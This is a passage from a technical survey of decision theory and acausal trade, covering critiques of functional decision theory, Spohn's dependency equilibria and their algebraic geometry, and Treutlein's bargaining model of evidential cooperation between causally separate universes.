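Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow FDT end up with more of what they want, at least in "fair" problems, where results depend only on how agents behave. They admit they cannot yet define fairness formally. Schwarz replies that the comparison depends on what one counts. FDT agents may face less blackmail, but someone who is actually being blackmailed does better by paying a small sum than by being ruined. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and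 followed FDT. Under FDT, he should have children, because otherwise he would probably not exist.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the charge that FDT is not specified well enough to give real recommendations. It also describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reply points out that one can construct such a case against any decision theory, which is why defenders call it unfair.

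Schwarz and MacAskill think that CDT can provide many of the benefits claimed for FDT. MacAskill would apply CDT to characters as well as acts. Defecting may then be the right act even if a cooperative character is the right one to have, because others can notice and respond to character. But a causally disconnected partner cannot notice the agent's character. Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, since this would cause the copy to cooperate too. The agent would have no such reason to cooperate with a partner that already exists beyond its causal reach.

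Schwarz would instead build CDT agents that care about others. If an agent values each unit for its partner at *w* units of its own, sharing is worth 2 + 2*w* and keeping is worth 3, ignoring what the partner's act contributes. The agent shares when *w* is above 1/2, the same threshold that EDT applies to *q* − *r*. This requires no logical counterfactual and no link between the two agents' reasoning. But such an agent is giving rather than trading, because it shares even with a partner that it knows will keep.

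## Dependency equilibrium: choices that are evidence for each other

Functional decision theory requires a graph of which computations would change along with the agent's own output, and there is no general method for drawing one. Evidential decision theory needs only *q*, the probability that the other agent shares given that one shares, and *r*, the probability that it shares given that one keeps. In 2003 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an equilibrium concept based on such conditional probabilities, and he developed it in 2007. He hoped to show that cooperation can be rational in a single, unaltered round of the prisoner's dilemma.

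Spohn keeps the usual assumption that no player's choice affects another's. Game theorists normally infer that each player must treat the choices as statistically independent. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, calls this inference a fallacy, because two events can be correlated without either causing the other.

### Equilibrium as a shared belief

Suppose both agents in share-or-keep hold the same belief about how likely each pair of choices is:

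| | Second agent shares | Second agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent shares** | *a* | *b* |
| **First agent keeps** | *c* | *d* |

For the first agent, *q* is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and *r* is *c*/(*c* + *d*). For the second, *q* is *a*/(*a* + *c*) and *r* is *b*/(*b* + *d*). The belief is a *dependency equilibrium* if every action with positive probability has the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it.

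An agent that might do either must therefore find sharing and keeping equally good, which means that *q* − *r* is exactly 1/2. Clearing the fractions gives one equation for each agent:

2(*ad* − *bc*) = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)
2(*ad* − *bc*) = (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)

Subtracting one from the other leaves (*a* − *d*)(*b* − *c*) = 0, so there are two families of solutions. If *b* = *c*, both agents share with the same probability *x*, and

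*a* = *x*(1 + *x*)/2, *b* = *c* = *x*(1 − *x*)/2, *d* = (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2.

Each agent then expects 3 + *x*. For example, at *x* = 1/2 the four probabilities are 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. This makes *q* 3/4 and *r* 1/4, and each agent expects 3.5.

If *a* = *d*, the agents can expect different payoffs. *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games* (Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz, 2025) writes out this family of equilibria for an equivalent game. At one end of the family, *b* is 0 and the other three probabilities are 1/3. The first agent shares a third of the time and expects 4, while the second shares two thirds of the time and expects 3. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player in a dependency equilibrium expects less than its *security level*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In share-or-keep this level is 3, so the payoffs can't be more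 unequal than this.

Superrational players hold one such belief, with *q* = 1 and *r* = 0. But Spohn and colleagues point out that the argument for superrationality works only in symmetric games. Their definition applies to any game with finitely many players and actions, so it also covers agents who want different things.

### The difference from correlated equilibrium

Game theorists already had a concept for choices that are not independent, the *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own action. The players are in equilibrium if none of them can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

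An agent told to share believes with probability *q* that the other agent has also been told to share. Disobeying doesn't change what the mediator told the other agent, so this probability stays at *q*. The three equilibrium concepts therefore compare different numbers:

| Concept | Value of sharing | Value of keeping instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2 + 2*s* | 3 + 2*s* |
| Correlated equilibrium | 2 + 2*q* | 3 + 2*q* |
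| Dependency equilibrium | 2 + 2*q* | 3 + 2*r* |

Keeping is better than sharing by 1 in the first two rows, so mutual keeping is the only correlated equilibrium of share-or-keep. A random signal that reached two disconnected agents from a common source could serve as the mediator, but it would not make sharing rational. Sharing can be rational only if an agent's decision to keep is itself evidence that the other agent keeps.

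Neither concept includes the other, as the game Hi-Lo shows. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. A mediator who tosses a coin and tells both to play high or both to play low creates a correlated equilibrium. It isn't a dependency equilibrium, because choosing high is worth 2 and choosing low is worth 1. Now suppose both players are convinced that their choices will differ. Both actions are then worth 0, so this belief is a dependency equilibrium but not a correlated one. Spohn and colleagues accept that such "bad" equilibria exist, and leave open which further rule of rationality should exclude them.

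### Actions with probability zero

If both agents are certain to share, *c* and *d* are zero and *r* is 0/0. Spohn's solution is to approach such a belief through others in which every action has some probability. A joint distribution *p* is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions *p*₁, *p*₂, … that converges to *p*, gives every action positive probability, and satisfies

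lim 𝔼ₙ(*u*ᵢ | *x*) ≥ lim 𝔼ₙ(*u*ᵢ | *y*)

for every player *i*, every action *x* that *i* takes with positive probability under *p*, and every alternative *y*. Here 𝔼ₙ is the expected value under *p*ₙ, and the limits are taken as *n* grows.

For mutual sharing, let *p*ₙ give probability (*n* − 1)/*n* to both agents sharing and 1/*n* to both keeping. The agents then always make the same choice, so for every *n* an agent's expected payoff is 4 if it shares and 3 if it keeps. Since sharing is better for every *n* and the probability that both share approaches 1 as *n* grows, mutual sharing is a dependency equilibrium.

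Spohn and colleagues also give an essentially equivalent definition without limits. Each agent has a ranked list of beliefs and evaluates each action using the first belief that gives that action positive probability. Here the first belief is that both agents share, and the second is that both keep.

This gives *r* a value, but we are free to choose that value. Suppose *p*ₙ instead gives probability 1/*n* to each of the two outcomes in which only one agent keeps, and the rest to mutual sharing. An agent that keeps is sure that the other shares, so *r* is 1 and keeping is worth 5. Copies that occasionally keep through independent random errors would have nearly this belief. Mutual sharing still counts as an equilibrium because the definition requires only that *some* suitable sequence exists, and any backup belief with *r* at most 1/2 is enough. But an agent that is certain both will share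 cannot tell from this certainty alone whether it should share.

### The folk theorem

The same construction works in other games. Spohn showed for two players, and Treutlein for any number, that a combination α of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium σ does. Suppose first that every action has positive probability in σ.

1. Let the players believe that they will all follow α with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, and otherwise all follow σ.
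2. If a player takes an action that is not its part in α, then the players must be following σ. The player therefore expects the others to act as they do in σ.
3. Since σ is a Nash equilibrium, no action against it pays more than the player's payoff in σ, which is at most its payoff in α.
4. If the player does its part in α, the others almost certainly do theirs when *n* is large. Its expected payoff approaches what α gives it, so no other action is better in the limit.

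If σ never uses some action, Treutlein adds a much smaller probability, proportional to 1/*n*², that one player takes that action while the others follow σ. Step 3 then covers this action as well.

Unlike in repeated games, nobody punishes anyone here. A player that departs from the bargain learns that the bargain was probably never in force.

Spohn and colleagues later strengthened the result by showing that the comparison can be with any dependency equilibrium, not just a Nash equilibrium. They consider this significant because it means that individually rational players can always reach a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning that no other outcome is better for some players without being worse for others.

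The theorem is much less helpful to an agent deciding what to do, because dependency equilibrium rules out only the bargains that one side would obviously refuse. Suppose each agent in the version of share-or-keep with degrees of sharing can choose 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Of the 121 possible pairs, 61 give both agents at least the 3 they get from mutual keeping, and all 61 are dependency equilibria. The other 60 are not, because they give at least one agent less than its security level.

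Spohn and colleagues suggest without argument that rational players might choose a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. In the original share-or-keep game, this criterion selects mutual sharing, which is at least as good for both agents as any other dependency equilibrium. But when the agents can share by degrees, 11 bargains meet the criterion, with payoffs ranging from 3 and 4.5 to 4.5 and 3.

### Where the belief comes from

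Treutlein proves that a dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the players' choices are independent in every distribution of the sequence that converges to it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, because the players can hold independent beliefs. Mutual keeping therefore remains an equilibrium of share-or-keep, and the theory doesn't predict that agents will trade.

The theory also takes the joint belief as given. Spohn and colleagues prove that if players know each other's joint belief, know that they all hold the same one, and know that everyone maximizes conditional expected payoff, then the belief is a dependency equilibrium. They compare this with a similar justification for Nash equilibrium and note that a public announcement easily creates such shared knowledge, but disconnected agents have no public announcements. Treutlein considers it too restrictive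 to assume a common belief unless something enforces it, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation. Treutlein uses the assumption only as a starting point for a model in which players know only the probabilities of each other's types.

Agents might be able to reach a common belief by reasoning. Spohn and colleagues model players who begin with a joint belief and repeatedly shift probability toward actions with higher conditional payoffs. This process may not converge, but if it does, it converges to a dependency equilibrium. Two of their three versions adjust each player's actions separately, which can gradually weaken the dependence the player started with. The third adjusts whole combinations of actions, which can preserve the dependence or even create it in players who begin with independent beliefs. But each player revises its beliefs privately, so players who start from different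 beliefs may reach different equilibria.

### The geometry of the equilibria

The two equations for share-or-keep are quadratic, whereas correlated equilibria satisfy linear inequalities. "All linear ease is lost," Spohn wrote in 2007, explaining why he could not offer a well-developed theory of dependency equilibria. Mathematicians have since developed one using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) introduced the *Spohn variety*, the set of all solutions to a game's equilibrium equations, including solutions with negative or complex numbers. The points in this set whose coordinates are all positive are the dependency equilibria in which every outcome has positive probability. The Nash equilibria among them are the points at which the players' choices are independent.

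For a typical game with two players and two actions each, the Spohn variety is an *elliptic curve*, a smooth curve that, unlike a circle, cannot be described by ratios of polynomials in one parameter. Share-or-keep is an exception because its curve breaks into simpler pieces, as *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) showed for an equivalent prisoner's dilemma. The pieces are the two families above, with *b* = *c* and *a* = *d*, which cross at the belief with probabilities 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8.

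In larger games, the set of dependency equilibria can have a much higher dimension. If ten players have two actions each, a joint distribution has 1,023 free parameters, and the equilibrium conditions typically remove only ten. So if the game has any dependency equilibrium in which every outcome has positive probability, it typically has a 1,013-dimensional family of them, though it usually has only finitely many Nash equilibria.

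Researchers disagree about how to define a dependency equilibrium at the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. Spohn requires only that the chosen action be at least as good as the alternatives in the limit. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, require all actions to be equally good in the limit, which fits the equations better. If the approaching distributions must also be genuine probability distributions, this stricter requirement excludes some ordinary Nash equilibria. For example, suppose a couple want to attend a concert together, and one of them gets 2 if both choose Bach and 1 if both choose Stravinsky. Both choosing Bach is a Nash equilibrium, but it is excluded because no belief about the partner's choice can make Stravinsky worth 2 to that person.

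Portakal and Windisch therefore let the approaching sequence include negative and complex numbers. This restores the Nash equilibria in typical games, though not in every game, but it also admits outcomes that no trader would accept. In share-or-keep, the outcome where one agent shares and the other keeps becomes an equilibrium. The sharing agent gets 2, so keeping must also be worth 2 to it, and 3 + 2*r* = 2 requires a "probability" of −1/2. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome because the sharing agent could guarantee itself 3 by keeping. Mutual sharing is an equilibrium under both definitions.

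Bouyer and colleagues study *conditional independence equilibria*, which use a graph to limit which players' choices may depend on each other. Each player is a point, and a line joins two players if their choices may be directly linked. If every path between two players runs through a third, their choices must be independent given the third player's choice. Only Nash equilibria qualify when the graph has no lines, and all dependency equilibria qualify when every pair of players is joined.

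In one of their examples, three people each decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant for one visitor but overcrowded with two. Going alone is worth 1, going to a crowded bar −1, and staying home 0. When all three choose independently, each goes about 29% of the time. If the second and third people's choices may depend on each other, there is a family of equilibria. Toward one end of this family, the second and third almost never go together and each goes about a quarter of the time, while the first goes about half the time.

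Such graphs could represent a universe in which an agent resembles some of the others but not all. However, the 2025 definition covers only beliefs that give every outcome positive probability. Suppose two similar agents play share-or-keep with each other and with a third agent whose choice is independent of theirs. The third agent always keeps, so every outcome in which it shares has probability zero and the definition doesn't apply.

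### Is a common cause necessary?

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Portakal and Windisch describe dependency equilibrium in terms of actions that influence each other in a causal loop. Spohn rejects any influence between the actions and looks for a common cause instead. The beliefs and desires that cause an agent's decision have usually had plenty of time to interact with other people's. The two prisoners in the original story may have committed crimes together for years, and they keep the habits of mind they formed together when the police put them in separate cells.

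Causal decision theorists reply by treating a choice as an intervention, which cuts the act off from whatever would otherwise have caused it. A common cause then cannot link the choices, because neither choice has a cause within the model. Spohn answers that decision theory itself explains an act by the agent's beliefs and desires, and that game theory can do the same.

In the resulting model, each player has one of several possible mental states, which are correlated between players, and the rules of rationality determine what the player does in each state. A pattern of mental states is in equilibrium if no state that occurs has a lower conditional payoff than another state the player might have had. This condition compares being one kind of agent with being another. Lewis would presumably object that an agent already in one state should compare the acts open to it now. If the agent also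 treats its own state as evidence about its partner, the probability that the partner shares is the same whichever act the agent chooses, as in a correlated equilibrium, so the agent keeps. Spohn and colleagues deny that an agent's awareness of its own state is information of this ordinary kind.

Even if Spohn is right about the prisoners, disconnected agents may have no joint history. Spohn and colleagues suggest that players could learn a dependence between their actions by recording how often each combination of actions occurs in real or imagined rounds of the game. Agents who have never observed each other can use only imagined rounds.

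Common laws of nature might provide a more distant common cause. Suppose an agent thinks these laws are equally likely to produce a universe in which 90% of agents share or one in which 10% do. If it regards itself as a typical agent, its own decision to share is evidence for the first possibility. Then *q* is 0.82 and *r* is 0.18, and the difference of 0.64 is enough to make sharing worthwhile. With 80% and 20%, the difference is only 0.36, and the agent should keep.

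But the belief in the 90% case is not a dependency equilibrium, because it gives keeping a probability of 1/2 even though keeping is the worse choice. If all agents followed this reasoning, they would all share in both universes, so an agent's choice would no longer be evidence about which universe it was in. The value of keeping would again depend on a backup belief about an act that nobody takes.

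Treutlein attributes the dependence between disconnected agents to the similarity of their decision algorithms and situations. He suggests that this dependence may be logical, which needs no common cause, or that the similarity itself may count as an abstract common cause. If the dependence is logical, the probabilities *q* and *r* must express an agent's uncertainty about what algorithms, including its own, will output. Spohn's definition can use such probabilities but does not provide a way to calculate them.

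## Treutlein's model: trade with agents known only by probability

Players in Spohn's theory know who the other players are and what each wants. A disconnected agent has to guess both, so its expected gain from a trade depends on how probable it thinks each kind of partner is.

### Rooms that may be empty

Armstrong proposed a simple model in a 2017 series of posts on *acausal trade*. Each of *N* separate rooms has some probability of containing an agent. An agent acts only in its own room, where it can lower its own utility to raise that of an agent in another room. The agents never meet or find out which rooms are occupied.

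Suppose there are two rooms, each occupied with probability *p*. Helping gets harder as it goes on, so that raising the other agent's utility by *x* costs *x*²/2 in total. Armstrong assumes that the two agents' choices are linked and that they divide the gains equally. An agent that gives *x* can then expect to receive *px*, for a net gain of

*px* − *x*²/2.

The gain is largest when *x* = *p*, where it equals *p*²/2. If both agents certainly exist, each gives 1 and gains 1/2. If *p* is 1/2, each gives 1/2 and gains only 1/8. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" because the partner is less likely to exist and each agent also gives less, since it expects less in return.

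The double decrease would not occur if the agents agreed on terms before either existed and weighted each agent's utility by its probability of existing. With equal probabilities, each would promise to give 1 however small *p* was. But an agent that finds itself existing would then lose 1/2 in utility for an expected gain of *p*, which is a net loss if *p* is below 1/2. Armstrong therefore also considers agents that join a trade only if they still gain from it once they exist.

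### Universes as players

Treutlein models *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) among many agents with different values. Oesterheld introduced the idea under another name. According to ECL, we should cooperate with similar agents in unreachable parts of a large universe, because our choice is evidence about theirs. A large enough universe probably contains many civilizations that make decisions much as we do, even if we cannot identify any of them.

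Treutlein models trade between causally separate universes as a Bayesian game with *n* players. Each universe is one player, run by whatever civilization lives there. Each player has a *type*, which consists of its values and its circumstances, including what it can do for other types. The types are drawn at random from a probability distribution that every player knows, called the *common prior*. Each player then learns its own type but not the others'.

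Write *p*(*t*′ | *t*) for the probability, according to a player of type *t*, that any particular other player has type *t*′. Write *v*(*t*′, *t*) for the utility that a player of type *t*′ produces for a player of type *t*. If all players of the same type act alike, a player of type *t* expects

*EU*(*t*) = *v*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) *v*(*t*′, *t*),

where the sum runs over all types *t*′, including *t* itself. The first term is what the player does for itself, and the second is what it expects from the other *n* − 1 players. When *n* is large, the second term dominates, and what a civilization does for itself in its own universe hardly matters to the total.

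The formula requires *additively separable* utilities, meaning that the value of the whole is the sum of what each universe contributes. A utility function that measures total happiness meets this requirement, but one that measures average happiness does not, nor does one in which a second universe full of great art adds less value than the first.

### Share-or-keep with two types

Treutlein's main example of a trade uses the payoffs of share-or-keep, except that the benefits go to a type's values instead of to a single agent. There are two types, and each other player is equally likely to be either. Some of the other players may therefore have the same values as a given player, who would prefer them to keep, because keeping produces 3 for those values and sharing produces only 2.

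Suppose there are *m* other players and the choices are perfectly dependent, so that either everyone shares or everyone keeps. A player then expects

sharing: 2 + *m*(½ × 2 + ½ × 2) = 2 + 2*m*
keeping: 3 + *m*(½ × 3 + ½ × 0) = 3 + 1.5*m*

Sharing is better only if *m* is greater than 2. With one other player, sharing is worth 4 and keeping is worth 4.5, so even perfect dependence doesn't make the trade worthwhile. Treutlein then considers ten players and gives the values as 22 and 18, but these are the values for ten *other* players. With ten players in total, *m* is 9 and the values are 20 and 16.5, so sharing is still better.

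The probability of each type matters more than the number of players. Let *b* be the probability that another player has the other type. When that player switches from keeping to sharing, one gains 2 if its type differs from one's own and loses 1 if its type is the same. The expected change is 2*b* − (1 − *b*), or 3*b* − 1, and one's own sharing costs 1. Sharing is therefore worthwhile when

***m*(3*b* − 1) > 1.**

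If *b* is 1/3 or less, no number of players is enough. An agent that thinks most of the universe shares its values has little reason to trade, because the agents whose choices are linked to its own would mostly give up something it wants.

Some players may not reason this way. Treutlein models this by dividing each type into cooperators, whose choices are linked, and others, whose choices are independent of theirs. With very many players, only the relative numbers of cooperators in the two types matter. If 90% of both types are not cooperators, the gains and losses from other players shrink to a tenth, and sharing remains the better choice. But suppose *b* is 1/2, all players of one's own type are cooperators, and only half of the other type are. Each other player then adds an expected gain of ½ × ½ × 2 and an expected loss of ½ × 1. These cancel, so sharing no longer makes up for what the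 player gives up.

### How fast the gains shrink

In share-or-keep, a player can give only at a fixed rate. Treutlein also studies a case where players can divide their resources between the two types' values, with diminishing returns on each. There are many players, both types are equally common overall, and each player thinks any other player is of the opposite type with probability *b*. If *b* is below 1/2, players of each type believe their own values are more common, which is possible because players' types can be correlated.

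Suppose first that the utility produced is the square root of the resources spent. Without trade, a player benefits only from players of its own type. If both types follow the best symmetric trade, each player's expected utility rises by a fraction

√((1 − *b*)² + *b*²)/(1 − *b*) − 1.

For small *b*, this is roughly *b*²/2, which is Armstrong's double decrease again. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly, particularly if the players have many resources. The table shows the percentage gains that follow from Treutlein's formulas.

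| Probability of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, 1 billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, giving falls quickly as *b* decreases. Each player spends half its resources on the other type when *b* is 1/2, but only 10% when *b* is 1/4 and about 1% when *b* is 1/10. With logarithmic returns, the fraction each gives is simply *b*. A player with a billion units that gives away half of them then loses only 0.7 of its 20.7 units of utility. Treutlein credits this more hopeful picture to Eric Drexler, who calls a world in which nearly everyone gains a great deal from cooperation a "Paretotopia".

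How quickly the gains disappear therefore depends on the shape of the players' utility functions, which nobody knows for distant civilizations.

### One set of weights for everyone

The fair terms are obvious when two types are mirror images of each other, but not in general. Treutlein proves, however, that any Pareto-optimal bargain, meaning one that leaves no gains unused, must have a certain form. Suppose that under some bargain, one player could still give up 1 unit of value for type A to produce 3 for type B, while another could trade the two at a rate of 1 to 1. If the first player makes that trade and the second gives up 2 units for B to produce 2 for A, both types end up 1 unit better off, so the bargain was not Pareto-optimal.

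To rule out such improvements, all players must exchange one type's value for another's at the same rate, which means maximizing the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein proves that the outcome is Pareto-optimal if utilities are additively separable and all players use the same positive weights. The outcome is not Pareto-optimal if players use different weights and can smoothly vary what they produce. When the set of options has corners, as in share-or-keep, slightly different weights can still lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome.

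The theorem does not determine the weights. Oesterheld suggested scaling the utility functions to have the same variance, so that no one gains an advantage by using large numbers. Treutlein objects that some players could then lose from the trade. In one example, the first player can give up 1 unit to save the second player 3, but the second player can do nothing useful in return. Both utility functions have the same variance, so they get equal weight, and the sum is greatest if the first player makes the sacrifice. A player that can foresee this has no reason to take part.

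### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein therefore proposes choosing the bargain directly and working out the weights from it. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash published in 1950, starts from a *disagreement point*, the outcome assumed to follow if no bargain is reached. If the players would get *d*₁ and *d*₂ there, the solution is the feasible pair of payoffs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that maximizes the product of their gains:

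(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂).

In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount they both spend on her goals. Bob's utility has diminishing returns. Each player who spends *s* units on his goals adds √(2*s) to it. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Alice spends 8.15 units on her own goals and 1.85 on Bob's, while Bob spends 3.15 on Alice's goals and 1.85 on his own. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob gets about 3.85.

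Both players spend 1.85 units on Bob's goals, although Alice has twice as much to spend. This follows from the theorem about weights, because they exchange Alice's utility for Bob's at the same rate only if they spend the same amount on Bob's goals.

The solution also selects a single outcome in share-or-keep when agents can share to any degree. If the first agent gives *x* and the second gives *y*, their gains over mutual keeping are 2*y* − *x* and 2*x* − *y*. The product of these gains is greatest when both share fully, so each gets 4. The solution therefore excludes all the lopsided bargains that are also dependency equilibria.

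Disconnected agents would still have to settle on this solution independently. Treutlein hopes it could be a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. The solution follows from a few plausible axioms, including that no gains go unused and that the units of utility don't matter. It also emerges when two players take turns making offers, with a very small chance that talks break down after each one.

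The best-known rival to Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could have gained. Treutlein found over ten times as many papers on Nash's solution in Google Scholar, but concedes that this may be partly because Nash was famous and published first. Treutlein also admits that expecting other agents to find the axioms plausible because you do is a judgment about psychology, not a result in game theory.

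With several types, Treutlein follows John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in raising each type's gain to the power of its prior probability before multiplying the gains together. Splitting one type into two identical ones then leaves the bargain unchanged. Suppose returns are square roots again, and everyone agrees that three quarters of players have one type and a quarter the other. Trade raises the common type's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to 0.39. These gains are much larger than the 5.4% each type gets when both think the *other* is the rare one, so disagreement about which type is rare harms trade more than rarity does.

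Even players who agree on the final payoffs may not know what each should do to reach them. Suppose each of two players can produce any pair of payoffs that add up to 1, including negative ones, and the agreed result is 1 for each. They could both produce 0.5 and 0.5, or one could produce 2 and −1 while the other produces −1 and 2. If the first player produces 2 and −1 while the second produces 0.5 and 0.5, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5, and the second player would have been better off without a bargain. Treutlein thinks this problem is unlikely in practice because it requires both players to have the same constant rate of exchange. The symmetric choice of 0.5 and 0.5 would also stand out in this example.

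### Threats

The Nash bargaining solution depends on the disagreement point, but disconnected agents never negotiate, so it is unclear what "no agreement" means for them. The natural candidate is the Nash equilibrium, in which every type pursues only its own values. In 1953, Nash proposed an alternative called the *threat point*. To improve its bargain, each player chooses what it would do if talks failed.

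Treutlein illustrates the difference by adding a hostile action to share-or-keep. The second agent can now also choose to get 2 for itself and leave the first with −3, or −4 if the first agent shares. Without threats, the disagreement point is 3 each and the bargain is 4 each. With threats, the disagreement point is −3 for the first agent and 2 for the second. The product of gains is then greatest when the first agent gets 2.5 and the second 4.75, which they achieve if the first always shares and the second keeps three quarters of the time. (Treutlein gives the solution as 5.5 and 2.75, but these are the gains over the threat point.)

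The first agent ends up with less than the 3 it would have had without any trade. Treutlein proves that such bargains can still be dependency equilibria, so requiring a dependency equilibrium does not rule out extortion.

Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL, because nobody makes any and it seems reasonable for a rational agent not to give in to them. But by the same reasoning, one could say that bargaining does not matter either, since no bargaining takes place. Treutlein leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

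### Splinter groups

In a bargaining problem, either everyone agrees or nobody does. Real agents could instead cooperate with only some of the others. A bargain is in the *core* if no group of players could guarantee each of its members more by cooperating only with each other.

The Nash bargaining solution can fall outside the core. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each if each pursues only its own goals. The first two can help each other while giving up little, and they get 5 each if they cooperate. They can also help the third player, who can do very little for them. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third contributes nothing. The first two would do better by cooperating only with each other. The outcome in which they get 5 each and the third gets 3 is in the core.

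Treutlein proves that with additively separable utilities, the core is never empty if a breakaway group assumes that outsiders will choose whichever of their own Pareto-optimal compromises is worst for the group. The core can be empty if the group instead expects outsiders simply to pursue their own values.

For example, if three players each pursue their own goals, they might get 5, 5 and 15, where the third benefits by chance from what the others do. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, but this leaves the third with 5. A stable bargain would have to give the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, which is not feasible. If the third player expects the worst from the others, it can count on only 5, so payoffs of 8, 8 and 5 are stable. But the third player then gets 10 less than if nobody had cooperated.

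Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* describes a similar case with money, in which two players can gain $2 each at a cost of $2 to a third. If all three cooperate, their combined gain is only $3, so no transfer can give the first two $2 each without leaving the third with a loss. Finnveden thinks the first two would probably cooperate and exclude the third.

Treutlein takes the empty core as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, and suggests a replacement meant to guarantee a stable bargain. Each player's disagreement payoff would be the most it could secure alone if the others formed whichever Pareto-optimal compromises were worst for it. But in the first three-player example, this again gives each player 3, so the Nash bargaining solution is unchanged and still unstable. Using a point in the core as the disagreement point would ensure stability. But no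 outcome is better for every player than a point in the core, so choosing one would settle most of the bargain in advance.

### What the players must already know

The common prior lets each player work out what the others believe, and therefore whether they would gain from a trade. Treutlein also assumes *common knowledge* of the model: everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Treutlein considers both assumptions unrealistic, at least for humans, and thinks that dropping the common prior might reduce the gains from trade or invalidate the analysis. A weaker version of common knowledge would require only that everyone thinks the model is probably right, thinks that everyone else probably thinks so, and so on, but Treutlein does not work this out.

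Types probably differ in what they know. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older abbreviation for ECL) points out that some value systems may know far more than others about potential partners. For example, if all the intelligent beings in a world had evolved the same values, they would find it hard to guess what anyone else might want. Value systems also differ in how well others know them, and a type that nobody has thought of will receive nothing.

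Finnveden drops the shared belief about actions that dependency equilibrium requires, and lets each side have its own estimate of its influence. Suppose Alice, who wants paperclips, thinks that following a cooperative procedure makes each agent like Bob, who wants staples, more likely to follow it by *c*(AB), and each other agent like herself by *c*(AA). Define *c*(BA) and *c*(BB) in the same way for Bob. If a deal costs Alice *l*(A) and gives Bob *g*(B), and costs Bob *l*(B) and gives Alice *g*(A), and one side can adjust how much it gives, then some deal benefits both sides when

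***c*(AB) *c*(BA) *g*(A) *g*(B) > *c*(AA) *c*(BB) *l*(A) *l*(B).**

In Finnveden's example, Alice can make 6 staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make 1 paperclip for each staple he gives up. Each has an influence of 0.1 on the other kind of agent and 0.2 on its own kind. The left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.04, so trade is possible. With equal numbers of each kind, both gain if Bob gives up between 2 and 3 staples for every paperclip Alice gives up. If Alice and Bob were the only agents, each would bear the full loss from its own contribution, so the right side would be 1 and they could not trade.

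In a large universe, then, weak influence does not by itself prevent trade, because it reduces an agent's expected losses along with its expected gains. Whether trade is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the agent's influence on the other type to its influence on its own type. For two types with the share-or-keep payoffs, this ratio must be above 1/2 if it is the same for both.

Researchers disagree about whether the ratio is that high. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) outlines a model in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In that case, cooperating would mostly be evidence that agents with the same values are also giving resources away. Finnveden also expects agents usually to have more influence on their own kind, so trade is possible only if helping the other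 side requires a small enough sacrifice to compensate.

Finnveden's condition still requires both sides to know all these numbers and to know that the other side knows them. The number of agents on each side cancels out of the inequality only if the two sides agree on it. They may disagree, because agents who treat their own existence as evidence will tend to think their own kind is common.

Another difficulty is that the large-universe results assume many players of each type. If there are as many types as players, an agent may expect only a few others with any particular set of values, however large the universe is. What the agent does for itself then matters again, as in the example with two types and one other player. Values may even vary continuously, with no sharp boundaries between types, which Treutlein thinks could raise new problems.

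Treutlein's most basic reservation is about the conditional probabilities. The model treats them as fixed before anyone chooses, but when two agents predict each other, what one agent concludes about the other may depend on how it has committed itself to respond. Treutlein therefore thinks that agents cannot settle their beliefs about each other before deciding how to act, because forming those beliefs already requires them to make choices.

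## Reflective oracles and embedded universal prediction: agents that model each other

Treutlein's last reservation was that agents who predict each other cannot settle their beliefs before they choose. The problem is sharpest for agents that learn by Bayesian updating. Such an agent assigns a prior probability to each world it thinks possible, and revises these probabilities as it learns more. If a possible world contains a second agent that reasons about the first in the same way, each agent's prior must cover the other agent, including the other's prior about it. Since 2016, mathematicians have known how to construct large classes of agents with such priors, but most of the agents they have built this way would still keep in a single round of share-or-keep.

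### The grain-of-truth problem

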